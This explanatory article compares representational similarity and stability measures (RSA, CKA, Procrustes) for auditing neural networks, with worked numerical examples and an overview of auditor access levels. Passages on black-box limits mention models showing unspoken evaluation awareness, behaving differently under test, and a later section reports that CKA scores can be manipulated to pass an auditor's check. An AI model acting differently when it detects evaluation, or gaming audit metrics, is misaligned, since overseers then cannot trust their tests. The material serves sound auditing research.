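# Representational similarity analysis and representational stability: which to use when auditing a learned model

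## What an audit of representations can ask

A trained neural network converts each input into a series of lists of numbers before it produces an output. The list at a given stage is the network's representation of that input, which many authors call an embedding. Representational similarity is the extent to which two sets of representations have the same arrangement, with inputs that are close together in one set also close together in the other. Representational stability is the extent to which a single arrangement stays the same after a specified change, such as rewording the inputs or retraining the network from scratch.

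Comparing representations by similarity is the older practice, and neuroscientists apply it to brain recordings as well as to artificial networks. Stability has drawn attention as a separate quantity more recently. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, proposes a measure of stability and argues that similarity methods do not capture it. The choice between the two depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer, and some questions require neither.

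### From inputs to a matrix

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to construct a representation matrix. A network is a chain of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The analyst runs n inputs through the network up to one chosen layer and records the activations, or values, of that layer's d neurons. These form the representation matrix X, with n rows and d columns. Each row contains the activations for one input, and each column contains the activations of one neuron, or coordinate, across all the inputs.

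The recipe leaves the analyst several choices. Image networks often produce a grid of activations instead of a list, which the analyst has to flatten into a row. A language model computes a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the analyst must decide whether to keep the last one, average them all or do something else. The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of layer. If all 500 inputs are customer-service questions, X holds no information about how the model handles chemistry questions.

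### Why look past the outputs

In the simplest audit, which needs no matrix, the auditor sends queries to the model and studies the answers. This is called black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for an informative audit and identifies two advantages: the results match how the system would behave in practice, and the same test still works after the developer changes the architecture. Inspecting activations has neither advantage, because a change in X may not affect the output and the auditor must choose a layer again for each new architecture.

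The argument for examining a model's internals is that queries can miss flaws. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system has too many possible inputs to be fully understood from its answers. They add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A newer worry is evaluation awareness, where a model can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview, which examined internal activations and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research evaluates models for developers and has a stake in wider access, but the figures are Anthropic's own. They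 support access to activations in general, but Anthropic was searching for one particular concept, not comparing how the model arranges a whole set of inputs.

Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. However, two networks can reach the same outputs through different representations, so an auditor who finds a difference in representations still has to check whether it affects behaviour.

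### The access it takes

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort model access into three levels. Black-box access covers queries and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as hidden activations or the probabilities behind each output. White-box access covers everything, including gradients (the signals that drive training) and the right to fine-tune the model (train it further). Computing X requires only the activations, so grey-box access is enough if it includes them. Casper and colleagues describe another arrangement that is enough, in which the auditor runs computations on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

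Developers have reasons to hesitate over giving even this much access. Charnock and colleagues warn that grey-box access can expose architectural details such as the size of hidden layers, and the number of columns in X reveals that size. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not specify what that means. Apollo Research points out that the Code does mention activations for a developer's in-house evaluators, though only where appropriate.

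Practice changed somewhat in November 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive according to need, which includes source code, training data and model checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, so an assessor who may run two of them and record activations can compare the model's representations at two points in training. However, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,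 welcomes the scheme but judges that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

Besides activations, the auditor needs a fixed set of inputs. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) fixes both the identity and the order of its reference examples before computing any comparison. If row 12 is a refund request in one matrix and a weather question in the other, comparing the two matrices is meaningless. Some audit questions also require a reference model.

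### Distances, angles and ranks

Nearly every measure of similarity or stability starts from a few simple operations on X. For example, a layer with only two neurons might represent input A, "Please refund my order", as (4, 3), input B, "I want my money back", as (3, 4), and input C, "Will it rain tomorrow?", as (0, 10).

The Euclidean distance between two rows is the ordinary straight-line distance. Between A and B it is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. Cosine distance ignores length and depends only on the angle between two rows. For rows x and y it equals

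1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x · y is the inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. For A and B the inner product is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Doubling A to (8, 6) would raise its Euclidean distance from B to 5.39 and leave the cosine distance at 0.04.

Repeating the calculation for every pair fills the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, an n-by-n table of distances. With cosine distance the example gives:

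| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

The two refund requests lie close together, and the weather question lies further from both. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes the same construction for brain recordings, where the columns of the data are measurement channels instead of neurons. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) explains how to read the result, using pictures of faces and houses as an example. Large entries between faces and houses indicate sensitivity to category, while small entries among faces that differ only in orientation indicate insensitivity to orientation.

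The table is symmetric and its diagonal is zero, so analysts keep one triangle and list its n(n−1)/2 numbers, as *ReSi* (2024) does. Three inputs give three numbers, and a thousand give 499,500.

The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, holds inner products instead of distances. Here its rows are (25, 24, 30), (24, 25, 40) and (30, 40, 100). *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) converts inner products to distances using the standard identity that the squared Euclidean distance between inputs a and b is K_aa + K_bb − 2K_ab, where K is the Gram matrix. For A and B that is 25 + 25 − 48 = 2, whose square root is the 1.41 found above. Cosine distances can be computed from the same entries. A developer could in principle give an auditor XXᵀ without X. The auditor could then compute every distance but could not recover what each neuron contributed.

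To compare two RDMs, analysts often use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number with its rank from smallest to largest and measures how well the two sets of ranks agree. It runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). In the example, the distances for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 0.04, 0.40 and 0.20, with ranks 1, 3 and 2. Suppose a second model gives 0.10, 0.90 and 0.15. The ranks are the same, so the correlation is 1. A third model with 0.10, 0.15 and 0.90 has ranks 1, 2 and 3. With m values and no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σδ²/(m(m²−1)), where δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. For the first and third models, it gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Because the correlation uses only ranks, the analyst doesn't have to assume that the two models' distances are on the same scale. But it also ignores how large the differences between distances are. If one model's distance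 between refund requests and weather questions doubled, a correlation of 1 would stay at 1 as long as the order didn't change.

Rotation turns all the rows together about the origin. A quarter turn takes A to (−3, 4), B to (−4, 3) and C to (−10, 0). This changes every coordinate but preserves all inner products, distances and angles. A rotation or reflection multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning that QQᵀ is the identity, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Many similarity measures therefore treat a representation and its rotated copy as the same. Klabunde and colleagues caution that this makes no sense when the axes carry a fixed meaning, such as a scale from dark to bright. Treating the two as the same is also unsuitable when an analyst uses only some of the columns, since a rotation changes what each column contains.

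*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) notes that shifting every row by the same amount leaves Euclidean RDMs unchanged, as well as Gram matrices after centering. The same shift changes cosine distances: in the example, subtracting 5 from every row's second coordinate moves the cosine distance between A and C from 0.40 to about 1.45. Analysts commonly remove this ambiguity by centering the data, which means first subtracting each column's average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does so by default. An auditor who reports cosine distances should record whether the data were centered.

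Principal components are one choice of rotated axes for centered data. The first points in the direction along which the inputs vary most, the second in the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Take four inputs at (2, 2), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). Both coordinates vary, but all the variation lies along one diagonal, so the first principal component places the inputs at 2.83, 1.41, −1.41 and −2.83, and the second places them all at 0. Real representations rarely vary along only one line. Analysts keep the leading components as a compressed version of X and lose any variation along the rest.

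### Four questions an auditor might have

These operations are useful only once the auditor has chosen a question. Four questions are common, and they differ in what the auditor needs besides X.

| Question | Needed besides X | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Has this model changed? | The earlier version's representation of the same inputs | A developer updates a chatbot a month after its audit |
| Are these two models alike? | The other model's representation of the same inputs | A developer wants a finding about its main model to cover a smaller variant |
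| Would the finding survive a perturbation? | A named perturbation | Fraud reports cluster together, and the auditor wonders whether they still would after paraphrasing |
| Does the representation support the task? | Labels, or a record of behaviour | A bank asks whether a layer separates fraudulent transactions from honest ones |

Change over time matters in practice because audits go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions fail. Drift in the representations could be one trigger. X doesn't record its own earlier values, so to detect drift the auditor has to store the matrix, or secure later access to the model, at the time of the first audit. Even an unchanged matrix gives limited reassurance, because, as Brundage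 and colleagues point out, a developer can keep the same checkpoint and still alter the system's risks by changing its instructions, filters or tools.

The same authors note that a developer may hold many variants of a model, including fine-tunes for particular customers and internal research models, so an audit of the best-known variant can miss a riskier one. Similarity between models therefore matters to an audit. Two separately trained networks have no neuron-by-neuron correspondence and may have layers of different widths. Their RDMs still have the same n-by-n shape, which is one reason the common similarity measures (RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance) compare overall arrangement rather than matching columns. A high similarity score means that the models resemble each other on the chosen inputs, which is a cause for concern if the reference model has a dangerous flaw.

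An auditor asking whether a finding is robust doesn't need a second model as a standard, but does need to specify what might disturb the finding. For example, a cluster of fraud reports could persist when the reports contain misspellings but break up when the developer retrains the model from a different random start. The choice of disturbance also determines what access the auditor needs. Discarding some coordinates requires only X, rewording the inputs requires new queries to the model, and retraining requires the developer's cooperation.

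Raju treats alignment with a task, meaning whether a representation supports that task, as distinct from both similarity and stability. A bank's model might represent transactions so that they separate cleanly by currency but not at all by whether they are fraudulent. The same X would then be excellent for predicting currency and useless for predicting fraud, so the bank cannot determine from X alone whether it supports a given task. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the label from the rows of X. A successful probe establishes that the information is present, but finding out whether the model uses it requires examining the model's behaviour.

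### Why "similar" and "stable" run together

Similarity and stability are easy to confuse, partly because people use the words interchangeably. A team whose model looks much the same inside after an update may say that the new version is similar to the old one, or that the representation is stable, and mean the same thing. The two can also be calculated in the same way. An analyst can measure similarity by taking an RDM from each of two models and correlating the ranks, and can measure stability by doing the same with two RDMs from one model, taken before and after a perturbation. Raju does it with RDMs from two halves of one representation's coordinates. A score of 0.9 might therefore measure the resemblance between rival models, the effect of last week's update or the effect of a few typing errors. To interpret it, a reader needs to know where the two matrices came from and, for a claim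 of stability, what the perturbation was.

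## How similarity between representations is measured

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists more than thirty measures of similarity between representations, according to *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024). RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance are among the most common. Each takes two matrices, X and Y, that hold two models' representations of the same n inputs, and returns a single number. These measures weigh the contents of the matrices differently, so two models can look nearly identical on one measure and only moderately similar on another.

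### Representational similarity analysis, step by step

RSA was developed in neuroscience to compare brain scans with computer models when the analyst doesn't know which measurement channel corresponds to which model unit. Matching channels to units directly can be difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data, according to *Representational geometry*. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed comparing RDMs instead.

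The analyst presents the same inputs to both systems, computes an RDM for each, and correlates the upper triangles of the two.

Suppose the inputs are two refund requests, A and B, and two weather questions, C and D. Four inputs make six pairs:

| | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in model 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Distance in model 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
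| Rank in model 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Rank in model 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Squared difference in rank | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.886. Both models put the refund requests close together and the weather questions close together. They differ only in which of those two pairs is closest and which pair is furthest apart.

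Pearson's correlation, which uses the distances themselves rather than their ranks, would be 0.949. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, prefer ranks because a brain scanner may distort distances nonlinearly. That reason doesn't apply when an auditor reads activations directly from a network, so the case for ranks is weaker there.

Four inputs are too few for a correlation of 0.886 to establish much. Nili and colleagues' toolbox includes a randomization test, which shuffles the order of the inputs in one RDM and recomputes the correlation each time. Four inputs have 24 possible orders, and two of them (the original order and the one that swaps A with B) give a correlation of 0.886 or more. A random order therefore has a 2/24 chance, or about 8%, of giving a correlation at least that high. The toolbox requires at least 20 inputs for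 this test.

### Comparing a model with labels or a hypothesis

RSA also works without a second model. The analyst can build an RDM from labels, giving each pair a 0 if the labels match and a 1 if they differ, and correlate it with the model's RDM. For the topics in the example, the label RDM is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Nili and colleagues accept RDMs from many other sources, including people's judgments of how alike two objects are and how often people confuse them.

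A hypothesis can specify degrees of difference as well as categories. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* reports a study of 256 images that varied in contrast, colour, spatial frequency and orientation. For contrast, the researchers gave a pair of images a dissimilarity of 1 if they were one level apart, 2 if two levels apart and 3 if three. Orientation needed a different rule because angles wrap around. The researchers designed the images so that the orientation RDM was almost uncorrelated with the other three (r = −0.008), and those three were almost uncorrelated with one another. Correlated RDMs would have made the results harder to interpret. For example, if all the fraudulent transactions in a bank's test set were also large, an RDM for fraud and an RDM for size would be nearly the same, and a high correlation with one could be due to the other.

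Label RDMs contain many ties, and Spearman's correlation can favor them over more detailed hypotheses as a result. The label RDM's correlation with model 1 is 0.828. A hypothesis that ranks all six distances as model 1 does, except that it swaps the ranks of BC and AD, has a correlation with model 1 of only 0.771, even though it orders more pairs of distances correctly. The label RDM ties the four cross-topic distances, so it can't put them in the wrong order.

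Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τ_A when some of the candidate RDMs have ties. The analyst counts the pairs of distances that two RDMs put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Six distances make 15 pairs. The label RDM orders 8 of them as model 1 does and ties on the other 7, so its τ_A is 8/15, or 0.53. The detailed hypothesis orders 12 as model 1 does and 3 the opposite way, so its τ_A is 9/15, or 0.60, which reverses the order of preference. In Nili and colleagues' simulation with 92 images and 12 subjects, two categorical RDMs significantly outperformed the true one under Spearman's correlation, but the true one scored higher under τ_A.

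Nili and colleagues regard a correlation above zero as a very low bar, because many hypotheses will explain some part of an RDM. They advise testing several hypotheses against each other. An auditor who finds that a layer's RDM correlates with fraud labels should therefore also test RDMs for amount, currency and country.

### The noise ceiling

Even a correct hypothesis will not correlate perfectly with a noisy RDM. The noise ceiling is the correlation we would expect between the true, unknown RDM and the noisy one. Nili and colleagues estimate a range for it from several subjects' responses to the same inputs.

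If the two RDMs in the example came from two people, and a third person's RDM has distances (0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2), the average of the three sets of ranks is the best available estimate of the true ranks. Correlating each person's ranks with that average gives an upper estimate of 0.96, which is too high because the average includes that person's own noise. Correlating each person's ranks with the average of the other two gives a lower estimate of 0.91, which is too low because an average of two people only approximates the true RDM.

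A hypothesis that scores between 0.91 and 0.96 fits as well as these data can show, while one that scores 0.7 leaves real structure unexplained. If the ceiling were only 0.4, the analyst would need better measurements before concluding much about any hypothesis.

A network with fixed weights usually gives the same activations for the same input, so an audit of a single checkpoint has little measurement noise. The noise ceiling is more useful for claims about a type of model. To test whether an architecture tends to organise transactions by fraud status, for example, an auditor can use separate training runs in place of human subjects. The ceiling then indicates how well any single hypothesis could fit all the runs.

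### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA to the comparison of neural networks, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used measures for the purpose. After centering the columns of X and Y, the linear version is

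CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The entries of YᵀX are inner products between a neuron in one model and a neuron in the other, so the numerator is large when neurons in the two models vary together across inputs.

Linear CKA can also be computed by comparing inputs instead of neurons, with the same result. It is the cosine of the angle between the centered Gram matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, when each is written as one long list of numbers. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and linear CKA uses the inner product as its kernel. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel based on a bell curve of the distance between inputs, and it gave similar results in most of their experiments.

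A small example shows how CKA treats directions of high and low variance. Two models, P and L, have two neurons each. In both models, one neuron responds strongly to topic. The other responds weakly to politeness in P and weakly to length in L.

| Input | Topic (both models) | Politeness (P only) | Length (L only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, polite refund request | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, rude refund request | 3 | −1 | −1 |
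| Short, polite weather question | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Long, rude weather question | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Every column already averages zero. The topic columns have an inner product of 36 with each other, and every other inner product between a neuron in P and a neuron in L is zero, so the numerator is 36² = 1,296. For each model, the squared norm in the denominator is 36² + 4² = 1,312. CKA is therefore 1,296/1,312, or 0.988, which is close to its maximum even though the models have only topic in common.

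Kornblith and colleagues give a formula that explains why. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th principal component and uᵢ the pattern of that component across the inputs, scaled to length 1, and let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

A match between two components counts in proportion to the product of their variances. In the example, topic has nine times the variance of politeness or length, so agreement on topic counts 81 times as much as agreement on either of those would.

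Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is an older method that omits these weights. It finds the weighted sums of neurons in each model that correlate most highly with each other. For P and L, its squared correlations average 0.5, because the models match perfectly on one of two directions and not at all on the other.

Kornblith and colleagues regard the weighting as an advantage. They found that networks trained from different random starts developed similar large components, and they observe that gradient descent, the standard training method, learns along high-variance directions first. Their argument holds up well when the aim is to describe what two networks mainly have in common, but it is less reassuring to an auditor concerned about a rare behaviour, which may occupy a direction with little variance.

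### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance takes a more literal approach. The analyst rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the mismatch that remains:

P(X, Y) = min over R of ‖X − YR‖,

where R ranges over all orthogonal matrices. A distance of zero means that the two clouds have exactly the same shape and size. The analyst doesn't have to search for the best rotation, because the squared distance equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖\*. The last norm, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches space along its main axes. If one model has fewer neurons than the other, Harvey and colleagues add columns of zeros to its matrix until the widths match.

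Analysts often center both matrices and divide each by its Frobenius norm, so that only shape affects the result. The distance then runs from 0 to √2. Papers differ in how they prepare the data and what they report. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), for instance, first reduces the data to a chosen number of principal components and reports an R² instead of a distance. An auditor therefore needs to record these choices along with the score.

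For models P and L, ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are both 40 and the nuclear norm is 36. After scaling, the squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2 × 36/40 = 0.2, so the distance is 0.45. Subtracting half the squared distance from 1 gives a similarity of 0.90, which is exactly the topic neuron's share of each model's variance. CKA is 0.988. When two models share only some directions, with equal variance in each, Procrustes similarity equals the share of variance in those directions and CKA equals the share of squared variance, so high-variance directions dominate both measures but have more influence on CKA.

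RSA gives a third result for the same pair of models. With Euclidean distances, each model places inputs on the same topic 2 apart and inputs on different topics either 6 or 6.32 apart. The models disagree about which cross-topic pairs are 6 apart and which are 6.32. Pearson's correlation between the RDMs is still 0.991, because the difference between 6 and 6.32 is small. Spearman's correlation is only 0.5, because it uses ranks and so treats the step from 6 to 6.32 as equal to the step from 2 to 6. Small differences in distance can therefore have a large or small effect on an RSA score, depending on which correlation the analyst chooses.

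### Changes that leave the scores alone

A measure is invariant to a change in the representation if the change leaves the measure's score the same. Klabunde and colleagues argue that a measure should be invariant to exactly those changes that don't matter to the question being asked. "Yes" in this table means the score stays the same.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Permutation of neurons | Uniform scaling | General linear map | Adding the same vector to every row |
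|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance and Spearman | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RSA, cosine distance and Spearman | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RSA, correlation distance and Spearman | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Procrustes, centered and scaled | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Procrustes, centered only | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

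Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two rows, and Nili and colleagues list it among the popular choices for RSA. To compute it, the analyst subtracts each row's average across neurons from that row. A rotation changes those averages, so RSA with correlation distance is not invariant to rotation, unlike the other versions. Stability measures that split the neurons into halves are not invariant to rotation either.

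A general linear map multiplies X by an invertible matrix, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. None of the measures in the table is invariant to such maps. One could argue that they should be, because a developer can multiply a layer's activations by a matrix A and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A without changing the network's outputs.

Kornblith and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a similarity measure should not be invariant to all invertible linear maps. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a map can turn almost any arrangement of the inputs into almost any other. A measure with this invariance, such as CCA, must give all those arrangements the same score. An auditor with 500 inputs and a layer of 4,096 neurons would therefore learn nothing from it.

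The drawback is that harmless differences can lower a score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that RSA and linear CKA are sensitive to unequal scaling of neurons and to duplicated neurons. Suppose a developer replaced model P's politeness neuron with nine identical copies. The new version would carry the same information, but its CKA with the original would be only 0.78. Tripling the original neuron's values would have the same effect.

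### The case for similarity scores

The main practical reason to use these measures is that they can compare models that have no neurons in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that CKA needs the same number of inputs in both matrices but not the same number of neurons. Procrustes distance also allows different numbers of neurons because of the added columns of zeros. All three measures can also compare two layers of one model.

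Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity measures could match corresponding layers across networks. They trained ten convolutional image networks with the same ten-layer design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with the versions of CCA they tried.

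They also used CKA to find a fault in a network that they had made eight times deeper by repeating layers. CKA indicated that more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were indeed adding nothing useful.

These results favor CKA, but its advantage depends on the kind of network. In Transformers, the design behind current language models, every measure Kornblith and colleagues tried identified layers with some success, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. The experiment didn't include RSA or Procrustes distance. Harvey and colleagues mention other studies in which Procrustes distance outperformed CKA, but caution that researchers haven't settled what "better" should mean.

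A second argument is that the choice among the many measures is less arbitrary than it seems, because they are mathematically related. An RDM of squared Euclidean distances becomes the centered Gram matrix if, for each entry, we subtract the averages of its row and column, add back the average of the whole table, and multiply by −½. In model P, for example, the squared distance between the two refund requests is 4 and all three averages are 20, so the entry becomes −½(4 − 20 − 20 + 20) = 8. The inner product of their rows is also 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8.

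The cosine between two RDMs treated this way is linear CKA, so RSA with centered RDMs and CKA are the same method under the right settings. When an ordinary RSA score differs from a CKA score, as it did for P and L, the difference comes from specific choices such as using ranks or leaving the RDMs uncentered.

Harvey and colleagues give a third argument, which relates the scores to what a model's later layers, or an auditor's probe, could read from a representation. Let z be a target with one number for each input, such as 1 for polite and −1 for rude. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the neurons, Xw, that tries to reproduce z. They choose the weights w to maximise the match between Xw and z, minus a penalty for large weights. The best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, so the best readout is proportional to XXᵀz for this model and to YYᵀz for the other.

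The inner product of the two readouts measures how well they agree on that target. Its average over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance is proportional to ‖YᵀX‖², the numerator of CKA, and normalising this average gives CKA. A CKA of 0.988 therefore means that readouts from the two models agree closely on average over such targets.

High-variance directions count for so much because of the penalty. Politeness varies little in model P, so a strong readout of it would need large weights, which the penalty discourages. For CCA, Harvey and colleagues penalise the strength of the output instead of the size of the weights, so low-variance directions count as much as any others.

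Procrustes distance places a stricter condition on the two models. Scale both matrices to a Frobenius norm of 1, and let E be the average squared distance between their readouts. Harvey and colleagues prove that

P⁴/r ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/r,

where r is roughly the number of directions in which the two Gram matrices differ, and is never less than 2. When P is small, E must be small too. The reverse holds only when r is small, because many slight differences can add up to a large Procrustes distance and still have little effect on the average readout. For models P and L, r is 2 and P⁴ is 0.04, so E is at least 0.02, and in this case it is exactly 0.02.

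The weakness of this interpretation is that it averages over targets with uncorrelated entries. Under such targets, two refund requests are no more likely to share a value than a refund request and a weather question, and few real tasks are like that. Harvey and colleagues show how to average over other sets of targets, derive the best and worst agreement over all targets of a given size, and suggest fixing a single target when the analyst has a particular hypothesis. An auditor worried about one capability can compute the agreement for that target from the same two matrices, and would learn more from it than from the average. For politeness, for example, the readout from model L is zero, so it has no agreement with the readout from model P.

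## When similarity scores mislead

A similarity score measures how similarly two models arrange a set of inputs, but auditors usually want to know more than that, such as whether the models behave alike or hold the same information. The score can fall sharply even when behaviour hasn't changed, and it can stay near its maximum after a layer has lost information that a task needs. Using too few inputs, or badly chosen ones, can also raise the score of two models that have little in common.

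### Low scores for models that behave alike

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when part of a representation shifts. Start with a centered representation X. Leave a subset S of the rows in place, move all the other rows a distance c in one direction, and compute the CKA between the original and the shifted version. As c grows, the score approaches

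ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E × √D,

where ρ is the fraction of rows in S, m is the average row in S, and E is the average squared length of all the rows in X. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which uses the variances λᵢ of the principal components to estimate how many directions carry substantial variance.

When some rows of a representation are shifted far enough, nearly all the variance in the shifted version is between the rows that moved and the rows that didn't. CKA gives most weight to high-variance directions, so as the shift grows, the score approaches a limit that depends on how much of the original variance was between those same two groups.

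In model P from the earlier example, the topic neuron has values of 3 or −3 and the politeness neuron has values of 1 or −1. If an update adds 20 to the politeness neuron for polite inputs only, the topic values don't change and polite inputs become easier to separate from rude ones. But the CKA between the old and new versions is only 0.18, and larger additions would bring it down towards 0.11. If the update had added 20 for the weather questions instead, CKA would be 0.99, because topic already accounted for most of the variance.

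A single outlier can have the same effect. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 100, moving one row of average length far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001.

Davari and colleagues first tested the result on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other in a random direction. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, even though the points within each cube kept their relative positions. Then they took an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and moved the representations of one class without crossing the boundaries of a linear classifier. CKA dropped to about zero, but the same classifier labelled over 90% of the images correctly in both versions. Moving the representation of one image out of 10,000 also produced low scores, though it had to move much further.

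They also showed that a developer can set CKA values almost at will. They retrained the network to keep its original outputs while matching a chosen table of CKA scores between its layers. The original network was 85.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% for a version with high similarity between all its layers and 85.4% for one with low similarity. They also produced tables that looked like a Christmas tree and a goblin, with accuracy falling by less than one percentage point. In the version with high similarity throughout, a group of images from one class had moved far away from everything else, although the training objective did not specify that change. A developer who knows which score an auditor will compute could use the same method to pass the test.

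Davari and colleagues don't conclude that CKA is useless, and accept that many applications may never encounter these shifts. They urge caution mainly when the analyst doesn't know how the model was produced, as is common for outside auditors. The problem also arises without manipulation. They cite a 2022 paper by Nguyen and colleagues that traced high CKA scores between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs.

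The geometry has changed in all these cases, so an auditor who only wants to know whether the representation is different can trust a low score. An auditor who wants to know whether behaviour has changed needs to test behaviour. It also helps to look for rows of unusual length and recompute the score without them. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, including Procrustes distance, but Procrustes distance gives little protection against outliers. In the example with 10,000 inputs, Procrustes similarity would fall to about 0.01. RSA with Spearman's correlation is much less sensitive to outliers, because displacing one input among 500 affects only 499 of the 124,750 distances, and using ranks limits the effect of each.

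### Nearly identical outputs from different representations

Two models can have nearly the same outputs without having similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models in which the probability of label y for input x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). The vector f(x) is the model's final representation of the input, and g(y) is a vector that the model learns for each label. Standard classifiers and language models that predict the next token have this form.

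If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map converts one model's representations into the other's. CKA can still be below 1, since it isn't invariant to all invertible linear maps. If the probabilities are only approximately equal, such a map is no longer guaranteed to exist.

Suppose, for example, that a model represents images of cats, dogs, cars and trucks as vectors of length 1 that point east, north, west and south, respectively. Each label's vector points the same way as its images and has length 10. A second model is the same except that the directions for dogs and cars are swapped. Given an image of a cat, both models assign "cat" a probability of 0.9999.

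Analysts often measure the gap between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. For these two models it is about 0.0005, but their linear CKA is only 0.5 when there are equal numbers of each kind of image. Making the label vectors longer brings the divergence as close to zero as we like and leaves CKA at 0.5. The outputs differ only in probabilities too small to notice. For a cat, the first model assigns "dog" a higher probability than "car", and the reverse is true in the second.

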